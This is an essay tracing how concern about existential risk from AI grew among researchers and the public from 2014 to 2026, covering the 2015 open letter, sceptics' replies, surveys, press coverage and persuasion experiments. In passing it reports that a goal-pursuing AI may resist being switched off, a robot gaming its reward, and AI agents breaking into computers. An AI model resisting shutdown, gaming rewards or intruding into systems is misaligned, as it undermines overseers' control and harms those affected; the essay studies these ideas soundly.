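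The programme began with overview talks on law, economics and the future of AI, followed by a session on jobs. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came late on the second full day. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind and Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London. By then the participants had spent two days discussing more conventional subjects, including during scheduled "free play" on the beach.

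The bluntest forecast came from Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). He told the conference that there was "certainly a significant chance" of human-level AI within the attendees' lifetimes. He expected that such machines would not be under human control and that ordinary humans would inevitably become less important, and he wanted social and legal arrangements to make this go well. His talk shows that some AI researchers accepted most of the argument without sharing the advocates' horror at its conclusion.

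### A letter about pitfalls

On 11 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute released a four-paragraph open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories note that AI is progressing steadily and could help to end disease and poverty. They recommend more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

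The letter's signatories mention only "potential pitfalls", whereas Bostrom and Hawking had talked about human extinction. The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence" or "existential risk". The signatories also present AI safety as a growing part of AI research and cite the sceptical 2009 panel as a forerunner.

A longer document came with the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, drafted a list of possible research projects with help from many others. They put the short-term topics first, including unemployment, the legal liability of self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They then divided the technical work into four problems:

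| Problem | Question, as the document puts it or in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" |

Their example of a validity problem comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor. The robot goes wrong for the same reason as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, but readers can understand the example without imagining the end of the world.

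Much of the advocates' argument reappears in the long-term half of the document. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite Omohundro and Bostrom for the point that a system pursuing a task has reason to avoid being switched off. They recommend research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown. They leave superintelligence until the end of the last technical section and introduce it mainly by quoting the 2009 panel and a Stanford project on the future of AI. The Stanford quotation contains the document's only explicit mention of a threat to humanity.

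They justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance. A homeowner pays a modest premium because the chance of a fire is small but not negligible. They thought few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of human-level AI was negligible, given that such confidence had proved badly wrong before. In 1933, for example, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, had called the idea of atomic power "moonshine".

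A sceptic can accept the insurance argument while conceding very little, which made it suitable for an open letter. But early safety research might not turn out to be useful, whereas an insurer promises to pay if the house burns down. The argument also supports only a modest investment, much less than most advocates thought the problem deserved.

### What the signatures show

*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre CSER, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by the day of its release. They included the president of AAAI and DeepMind's three founders. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known leaders of deep learning, also signed. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AAAI's magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter.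 The editor reported that they included artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals as well as many AAAI Fellows, so the total gives little idea of what AI researchers thought.

Russell is first on the open letter's list of signatories, Musk is 37th and Hawking is 46th, which reversed their order of prominence in the publicity of 2014. The press soon returned to the earlier order. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* named Hawking and then a signatory from Tesla, and said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase that does not appear in the letter. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed thirteen outlets as a sample of the coverage.

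The signatures show that many leading researchers thought work on safety was respectable and timely, but not that they agreed about existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from LeCun. Both had signed the 2015 letter. So had Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had written an essay arguing that AI would empower people, not exterminate them. Commenters on the LessWrong thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* were appalled by the essay, though one pointed out that Etzioni had co-written a widely read paper on AI safety in 1994.

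The views in this table date from different years, but they show how much the letter left open:

| Signatory | Position taken elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99% chance of an existential catastrophe |
| Yudkowsky | If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies |
| Goertzel | AI is an existential risk, but nobody has shown that disaster is very likely |
| Horvitz | Even a small chance justifies time and effort, because the stakes are high |
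| Etzioni | AI will empower us, not exterminate us |
| LeCun | Chance of an existential catastrophe effectively zero |

LeCun's position was consistent. When asked about Musk's fears, he said that people still needed to think about an AI uprising and design precautions, even if it was very unlikely and very far off. Many sceptics and advocates therefore agreed that the next step was for some capable people to start preliminary research. The letter recommended only that step, which is probably why so many people could sign it.

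A statement from May 2023 provides a rough comparison. Many of the best-known AI scientists signed its single sentence, which named "the risk of extinction from AI" and ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign. Hinton and Bengio did, but both had become much more worried by then, so the comparison reflects changed opinions as well as changed wording.

The letter still had practical results. On 15 January Musk announced his $10 million for research grants, which Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, described as a way to carry out the letter's recommendations. Researchers could now get funding for safety work and do it without much embarrassment.

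Most of the field remained uninterested. The deep-learning researcher quoted above recalled that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun played down the danger at first, just as their long-neglected methods were starting to work. Bengio soon came to think that a few people should study it, though he saw more pressing problems. By about 2016 open mockery had become less common. When the quoted researcher told strangers at conferences about trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and describe their own work on computer vision. In the memoir, the researcher compares this to the politeness people show a cult member.

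### Brooks on how hard intelligence is

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, responded to that year's publicity about AI risk by advising people to relax. He called the worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering".

Brooks argued that people were mistaking progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. Deep learning could label a picture of a cat, but the system did not know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no goals of its own. The Roomba, perhaps the most independent robot in the world, could find its way around rearranged furniture and circle a dirty patch until it was clean, but it did not know that houses or people exist. Brooks thought a successfully malevolent machine would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or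 other tools, and enough understanding of people to outwit them. He thought this would most likely take centuries, and said that we would be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentions of a lizard in thirty years.

He also did not think faster computers alone would solve these problems. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird, which they did by working out the mathematics of stalling.

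Brooks knew better than almost anyone how badly robots cope with ordinary rooms. But he also cited a study by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else, and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That would make his own estimate of centuries a guess too. Russell made a similar point with the rest of the Rutherford story. Less than 24 hours after Rutherford dismissed atomic power, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell wrote that the decisive idea can come hours, rather than centuries, after an expert calls something impossible. One case does not show that experts usually underestimate progress, and AI researchers had more often promised too much.

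Brooks and Selman disagreed about what the same results in image recognition showed. In November 2014 Brooks wrote that researchers "just haven't made much progress on" the symbol-grounding problem, which is how to connect a machine's categories to the things they stand for. Two months later Selman told the Puerto Rico conference that systems were finally becoming "grounded in the world". AI's later progress in mathematics and programming has favoured Selman's view, although neither field tests the dexterity that Brooks also thought necessary.

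Brooks also assumed that a dangerous AI must be malevolent, which Russell and the advocates denied. A Roomba that doesn't know people exist is harmless because it is weak. Brooks could reasonably have answered that a machine so ignorant would never become powerful, but a machine can understand people well without having been built to care about them.

In 2018 Brooks said that none of the people who worried about future AI had "ever done any work in AI itself". A reader at Econlib called this false and named six researchers who had written a 2016 paper on AI safety problems, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Russell and Omohundro were earlier counterexamples.

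### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and that overpopulation might then kill many of them, but said it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

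Ng allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he did not know how to work on something so distant. He also thought that human-level AI required new ideas, because people must learn in a very different way from existing programs. Translation programs had been trained on far more Chinese and English than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng repeated the comparison with Mars at a conference in 2016.

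One reply is that a distant problem may need long preparation. MIRI argued in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) that the work would take several decades and might prove harder than managing climate change, which thousands of researchers and officials were already studying. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell objected to the comparison with overpopulation on Mars, because few people were trying to populate Mars but companies were spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He thought developing AI was more like moving humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

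Neither reply answers Ng's claim that nobody could do anything useful yet. The research document gives a better answer because it lists things to do. One of them is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought this might help to give powerful systems the right values, and one of the two papers they cited for it was by Ng and Russell, from 2000. So Ng had already done some productive work on the problem, though for other reasons. It was uncertain whether such early methods would still apply to the machines that eventually arrived, and this uncertainty was the strongest part of Ng's case.

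### Lanier's religious story

In *The Myth Of AI*, the talk that began the discussion on Edge, Lanier (2014) objected to the story people told about AI, in which engineers create a new form of life that soon gains supreme power. He did not object to the research itself, and he liked pattern recognition and had worked on it. He thought the story repeated old religious ideas about the end of days and a god whom people should fear, and that it did harm. In his view, it led to exaggerated promises, then to disappointment and periods when funding dried up. It also hid the people behind the machines. Translation software depended on examples taken every day from millions of unpaid human translators, while the owners of the computers could say that the work was all for the AI. Lanier compared these owners to priests who had peasants build pyramids for a god.

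He then imagined a cheap drone that can kill people and that anyone can print at home. Teenagers, terrorists or an AI might send out swarms of them. Lanier argued that the danger was the same in each case and came from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. Society would have to find some way to control the drones, he thought, and talk of AI was "a massive misdirection" from that uncomfortable political task.

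The comparison with religion does not refute any of the four steps, because a claim can resemble a religious one and still be true. It does give a reason for suspicion, since people who want to believe in an apocalypse will accept weak arguments for one. MIRI replied to the point about actuators that hands are not the reason humans rule the planet. The police could outthink teenagers who owned Lanier's drones, but a superintelligence might find another way to get what it wanted after people had locked up every drone. MIRI also pointed out that trading software had nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than anyone could react, without any actuator of the kind Lanier had in mind.

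Lanier and others in the discussion were mostly answering the newspapers, which had brought them the subject in a form that was easy to refute. Lanier summed up Hawking and Musk as saying that the machines "must be stopped", though both had asked for something milder. The physicist Lee Smolin thought that people worried about AI offered only a prediction based on Moore's law, which MIRI and Bostrom had rejected. In its reply, MIRI suggested that some participants had not had time to read *Superintelligence*.

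### Do distant dangers distract from present ones?

Lanier's charge of misdirection is one version of a broader objection, that attention to a future catastrophe helps people ignore present harm. Ng applied the objection to jobs, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that companies were using the hype about evil AI to whitewash the much more serious problem of people losing their work. Researchers who studied bias in existing systems applied it to discrimination, and "AI safety" and "AI ethics" eventually became rival camps. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, restated the objection in *The AI Con* (2025). They treat predictions of doom and promises of utopia as two forms of the same hype, which serves the companies that sell AI and draws attention away from the people AI already hurts.

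The objection has some force because money, research time and newspaper space are limited. A company may also find it convenient to discuss a hypothetical superintelligence instead of how it treats its workers now. But a motive for spreading a claim is not evidence against it, and the advocates' institutes had made this claim long before the large AI companies took it up. The 2015 research document had also put jobs, privacy and liability ahead of superintelligence.

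Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether concern about catastrophic risk displaces concern about immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group was more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

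This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide. But the experiments measured what members of the public said shortly after reading headlines, so they can't show whether governments pass different laws, or foundations make different grants, when extinction dominates the debate for years.

### Eighty AAAI Fellows and one question

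By 2016 both sides were appealing to surveys. Etzioni disliked the news coverage of *Superintelligence* and thought that Bostrom relied too much on his own polls of researchers, so he arranged another. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire to 193 of its Fellows, senior researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. Its one question gave Bostrom's older definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

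| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted 92.5% of the Fellows as disagreeing with Bostrom. His article was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

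Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had measured when the Fellows expected superintelligence, not whether it worried them. Russell was himself one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom also expected superintelligence later than most of the researchers he had polled, so Etzioni's method would have classed him as unconcerned even though he wrote *Superintelligence*. Dafoe and Russell noted that the same figures would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They asked whether people should also ignore the dangers of climate change that lie more than 25 years ahead.

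Dafoe and Russell were right about the question, and Etzioni's results do not conflict with Müller and Bostrom's. Etzioni's sample was better in some ways, since it was larger than the group of most-cited authors and a higher proportion replied. Dafoe and Russell's evidence of concern was weaker than it sounded. They reported that more than half of the most-cited authors saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, but only 29 of those authors had replied, and "bad" included results well short of an existential catastrophe.

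Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a response published on 2 November 2016, he apologised for this and said Bostrom had accepted his apology. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that scientists should judge the risk from data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not say whether he now thought his survey had asked the wrong question.

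## How much attention the subject received

The surveys that Etzioni and his critics argued over covered only what AI researchers believed, not how much attention everyone else paid to the subject or whether the advocates' choice of words and spokespeople made any difference. Judging that requires a record that starts well before the advocates did, and the New York Times archive is the longest available.

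### Thirty years of one newspaper

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied how the newspaper wrote about AI from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. Horvitz had set up the AAAI panel. The study had five steps:

1. They collected every article from those years, more than 3 million in all.
2. They split the articles into paragraphs and kept those containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000.
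3. They paid three people to read each paragraph, at 15 cents a time. These annotators rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked any hopes or fears it mentioned from a list.
4. They threw out the paragraphs that had little to do with AI and grouped the rest by article and year.
5. For each year, they worked out what percentage of the articles about AI mentioned each hope or fear.

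The fear closest to the advocates' argument was "loss of control" of powerful AI systems. Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples. They listed harm from a singularity separately, so some paragraphs about human extinction may have been counted under that heading instead.

They also had to decide how many of the three annotators needed to tick a fear for it to count. They tested this threshold on a different fear, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that at least one annotator had ticked for it.

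| Annotators who must agree | Ticked paragraphs that really expressed the fear | Genuine paragraphs kept |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because the researchers did not look for genuine paragraphs that all three annotators had missed. They required only one annotator's vote because many of the hopes and fears were rare, and a stricter rule would have discarded much of the little data they had.

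Coverage of AI fell when funding collapsed in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds became much more common after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Fears about jobs and hopes for health care also rose sharply. Complaints about too little progress in the field peaked in 1988 and then became rarer.

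### How thin the numbers are

The finding about loss of control rests on 231 mentions in thirty years, or about eight a year. If annotators were as accurate about this fear as they were about military uses, the number of genuine mentions is

231 × 0.81 ≈ 187,

or about six a year. Had Fast and Horvitz required two votes, they would have kept about 59% of those, or 110, fewer than four a year. With so few cases, a single film or one interested reporter could noticeably change the figure for a year. The 1980s are especially thin, since the archive covers only their last four years and coverage of AI was falling for most of that time.

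The 81% may also be too high, because annotators can recognise a killer drone more easily than a loss of control and so probably made more mistakes about the second. But these mistakes need not have produced a false trend. If the same proportion of ticks was wrong in every period, the ratio between periods would stay the same.

A bigger problem is that the count includes articles that mention a fear without endorsing it, and it covers a wider subject than existential risk. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples of loss of control comes from the newspaper's 2009 story about the AAAI panel, whose members mostly discounted the danger. The quoted passage is about computers that wage war or chat with customers, and it does not mention superintelligence.

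Fast and Horvitz checked the trend against Reddit. They used the annotated newspaper paragraphs to train a program to recognise loss of control, and ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a test on 100 posts, about 80% of those it flagged were correct. The share of posts about loss of control rose much as it had in the newspaper over the same years, which makes it less likely that the trend was specific to one newspaper. But the two results are not really independent, because Reddit users often discuss newspaper stories and the program was trained on newspaper text.

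### What the public told pollsters

Opinion polls can measure worries that people never write about. In spring 2015, less than three months after the open letter, the Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 American adults by telephone how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Of those polled, 44% were very or somewhat worried, and 55% were not too worried or not at all worried.

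Among respondents who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 44% were worried, compared with 47% of those who had heard nothing. This is some evidence that the headlines of 2014 did not cause the worry, but education complicates the comparison. Graduates were more likely to have heard a lot and much less likely to worry (28%, against 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school), so the news might have alarmed some people without this showing in the totals. Only about 120 respondents had heard a lot, too few to separate the two effects.

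Pessimism about AI also predated the advocates' institutes. In 1987, another polling firm asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 39% expected more harm. When Monmouth repeated the question in 2015, 42% did. The share expecting more good had fallen from 20% to 11%, mainly because more people expected equal amounts of both.

The advocates' effect on public worry before 2015 cannot be measured from polls, because nobody seems to have asked Americans about the threat to human existence before Monmouth did. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists 45 good surveys, and Monmouth's is the oldest. The later ones are hard to compare with it because their wording differs so much. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, 50% of Americans agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat. In a 2018 Brookings Institution poll, only 32% said that AI was a threat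 to humans at all, which is a much weaker claim.

The best comparison comes from Monmouth, which asked the same question again in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Of 805 adults, 55% were worried (Monmouth University Poll, 2023), 11 points more than in 2015. Sampling error cannot easily explain a rise that large. Nearly three times as many people as in 2015 had heard a lot about AI, but those who had were again about as worried as everyone else.

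### Money and research

Spending on the problem rose faster than any of these measures, from a very low level. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligence spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. Nearly all of the 2014 money paid for work at two institutes, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme to reduce the risk. Musk's gift of $10 million in January 2015 was nearly six times the field's spending in 2014.

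The estimates are rough. Their author assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including equipment, and guessed from conversations how much of their time these researchers spent on safety. When a researcher left a charity for Google DeepMind, recorded spending could rise about tenfold even though the same person was doing the work. The estimates also leave out researchers who worked on keeping systems under control for ordinary engineering reasons. Even so, the growth was too large to be explained by these problems alone.

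The evidence on research output is weaker still. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field posted on LessWrong in 2026, includes a chart of dated events in each line of research. The chart is almost empty until 2012 or 2013 and fills up quickly between 2015 and 2017, when the first technical programmes appeared. According to the history, the chart's height reflects how thoroughly events were collected, so the chart is better evidence for the order of events than for how much work people did.

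### Whose attention rose first

A few experts took up the subject on the AAAI panel, which started work in 2008, more than a year before coverage of AI began to rise steeply. But public talk of a singularity had partly prompted the panel. After its report, most researchers went back to other subjects.

Sustained attention came from the public first. The newspaper published more about AI from late 2009, and Reddit users wrote more about loss of control in the years before 2015, whereas most of the money and technical research came after 2014. The gap is smaller for attention to the existential risk alone. Hawking's BBC interview came less than six weeks before the open letter, so many of the researchers who signed must have been changing their minds during the same months as the public or earlier, as Selman's account suggests. Yearly totals cannot show who influenced whom over such a short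 period.

### Four explanations

It helps to divide the growth in coverage into two parts:

articles mentioning loss of control = articles about AI × share of them that mention it

If the newspaper published three times as many articles about AI, and the share of them that mentioned loss of control also tripled, readers would come across the fear nine times as often. The two increases may have different causes.

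The success of deep learning is the most likely cause of the rise in coverage. Fast and Horvitz call the reason unclear, but note that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and the front-page story about the AAAI panel. One story is unlikely to have kept coverage growing for six years, whereas the technology gave reporters something new to write about each year. Driverless vehicles and computer vision were among the subjects most closely associated with AI in the newspaper between 2010 and 2015. Deep learning also explains why optimistic and pessimistic articles increased together, which a campaign of warnings would not. The dates fit imperfectly, since much of the progress in recognising images and speech came after 2009, when the rise began.

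Most of the better framing, including MIRI's new name and the books by Armstrong and Bostrom, came more than three years after coverage of AI began to grow, so it cannot have started the rise. Framing could still have increased the share of articles that mentioned loss of control. But the shares that mentioned lost jobs and better health care also rose sharply, although no institute like MIRI chose the vocabulary for either subject. A particular hope or fear about AI can evidently spread without such help once AI is in the news.

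Famous supporters better explain the attention in 2014 and 2015. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples, from a 2015 newspaper article, explains what leads "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry", so in this case the newspaper was discussing the fear because of who held it. Their influence is clearest in the funding figures, where AI Impacts attributes the growth of smaller technical projects in 2016 to grants that Musk paid for.

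Films better explain why people were already worried than why attention increased. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, before the newspaper study begins, and the link between AI and science fiction in the New York Times was strongest in the early 1990s, when coverage of AI was near its lowest. But the share of AI articles that discussed fiction grew over the thirty years, and a new film prompted Hawking's 2014 article. The Monmouth results also fit the idea that films made people worried, since those who worried without having heard anything about recent AI must have had some other reason.

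Framing probably mattered more to AI researchers than to the public. Russell's version of the argument gave them a familiar technical problem, and the open letter they were asked to sign was mild. But there is some evidence that presentation had limited influence even on researchers. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists reasons why they might resist the argument however well it is presented, including their careers, their funding and the threat that a superior machine poses to their self-esteem. After he and a colleague published a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them with concerns about its possible effect on the field's funding.

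Yampolskiy's explanation is too convenient for his own side. He compares sceptics to people who deny climate change, and appeals to a consensus of the "AI Safety community", whose members mostly joined because they thought the danger was real. Advocates had careers and funding at stake too. But if he is even partly right, some of the readers advocates most wanted to reach would have remained unconvinced whatever titles or examples the advocates chose.

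### Testing essays on readers

Researchers cannot rerun history with different book titles, but they can give people different texts and compare their reactions. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, did this on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he explained that he had been trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to find out whether any existing essays were better.

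Alexander assigned each volunteer one of five essays based on the last digit of their date of birth. Four argued that AI was dangerous: a long illustrated piece from the website Wait But Why, a draft of his own list of questions and answers, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written theirs. Seventy percent read to the end.

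About half the volunteers also answered the questions before reading. Alexander, in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, reports that concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Each of his other questions corresponds roughly to a step of the argument:

| How likely is it that ... | Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 1 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
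| it will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 2 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it will become superintelligent within one year? | 2, fast version | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile? | 3 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 4 | 6.8 | 7.1 |

These readers were most doubtful about when superintelligence would arrive and how quickly it would develop, though the argument does not strictly depend on either. They were more willing than most AI researchers to accept that it would be dangerous. The word "hostile" in the questions may have caused confusion, since the argument does not require the machine to be hostile.

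The four warnings all did better than the placebo, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to have detected a big difference. With 3,627 people in five groups, each group had about 725. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is a guess, chance alone would rarely separate two groups by more than

1.96 × 2.5 × √(2 ÷ 725) ≈ 0.26 points.

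So for these readers, reading any of the essays seems to have mattered more than which one they read.

The readers' comments varied much more than their scores. Cantor's essay was the most academic in style and relied on the authority of Russell and Bostrom. One reader called it long, wordy and dry, although it was only about a fifth as long as the others. Another distrusted its list of important people because she could not tell whether Cantor had picked only those who agreed with him. She stopped reading when he suggested that she must be expecting a paperclip maximiser to see that paperclips are a stupid goal, because she had not expected that. A third thought the essay would suit a good popular science magazine and that its greatest advantage was sounding "mainstream".

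In October, Alexander (2016) surveyed the volunteers again for *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*. About 0.2 of the original half-point rise had disappeared, and he estimated that roughly two thirds of the effect remained. The group that had read Cantor's essay kept less of its gain than the others, which Alexander attributed to chance. Only 2,347 people took part this time, and a commenter suggested that the missing 1,280 might have disliked the whole idea. Their absence could make the effect look more lasting than it was, but it could not have caused the first rise, which Alexander measured on a single day.

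Another commenter pointed out that anyone given a warning about AI could tell what Alexander hoped to hear and might have raised their score to be polite. Alexander replied that some of the placebo group had not realised they were in it and wrote to ask what their essay had to do with AI. This answers only part of the objection, because the people who read the warnings could still tell what he hoped to hear.

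The volunteers were also unusual because they already liked Alexander's blog, where he had often discussed AI risk. About 60% knew the debate at least fairly well, and only 2% had never heard of it. Those who knew only a little became 0.8 points more concerned, but the difference from the average was too small to mean much. The results therefore give little guidance on how a stranger would react, and none on how an AI researcher would.

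### An evening at Harvard

Soares helped to run a similar test on a live audience ten years later. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

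About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their median rose from 50% to 70%. The median rose more because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order of size, so it rises by 20 points when that answer moves up one range. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

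| How much they already knew | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' views changed most, as one would expect of people hearing the arguments for the first time. The apparent reversal among experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares treat it as tentative. They suggest that experts may have gained more from Kestin's objections, such as his question about whether systems trained on human writing would understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI.

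The survey had no control group. People answered just after a talk by Soares, who wanted them to be worried and had co-written both the book and the study, and nobody asked them again a month later. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before the talk, their median estimate was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. The survey is reasonable evidence that a talk can change the views of interested newcomers, but it can't show how the title affects people who see it and stay at home.

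In both tests, people's views moved a little in the direction the speaker or writer wanted, and Hoes and Gilardi found the same with headlines and a much broader sample. But everyone in all three tests had agreed to take part. An average gain of half a point among readers of a long essay is too small to explain a national change in opinion unless a large part of the country reads it.

By autumn 2026, Americans could judge the risk from more than essays, including news reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published by Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.
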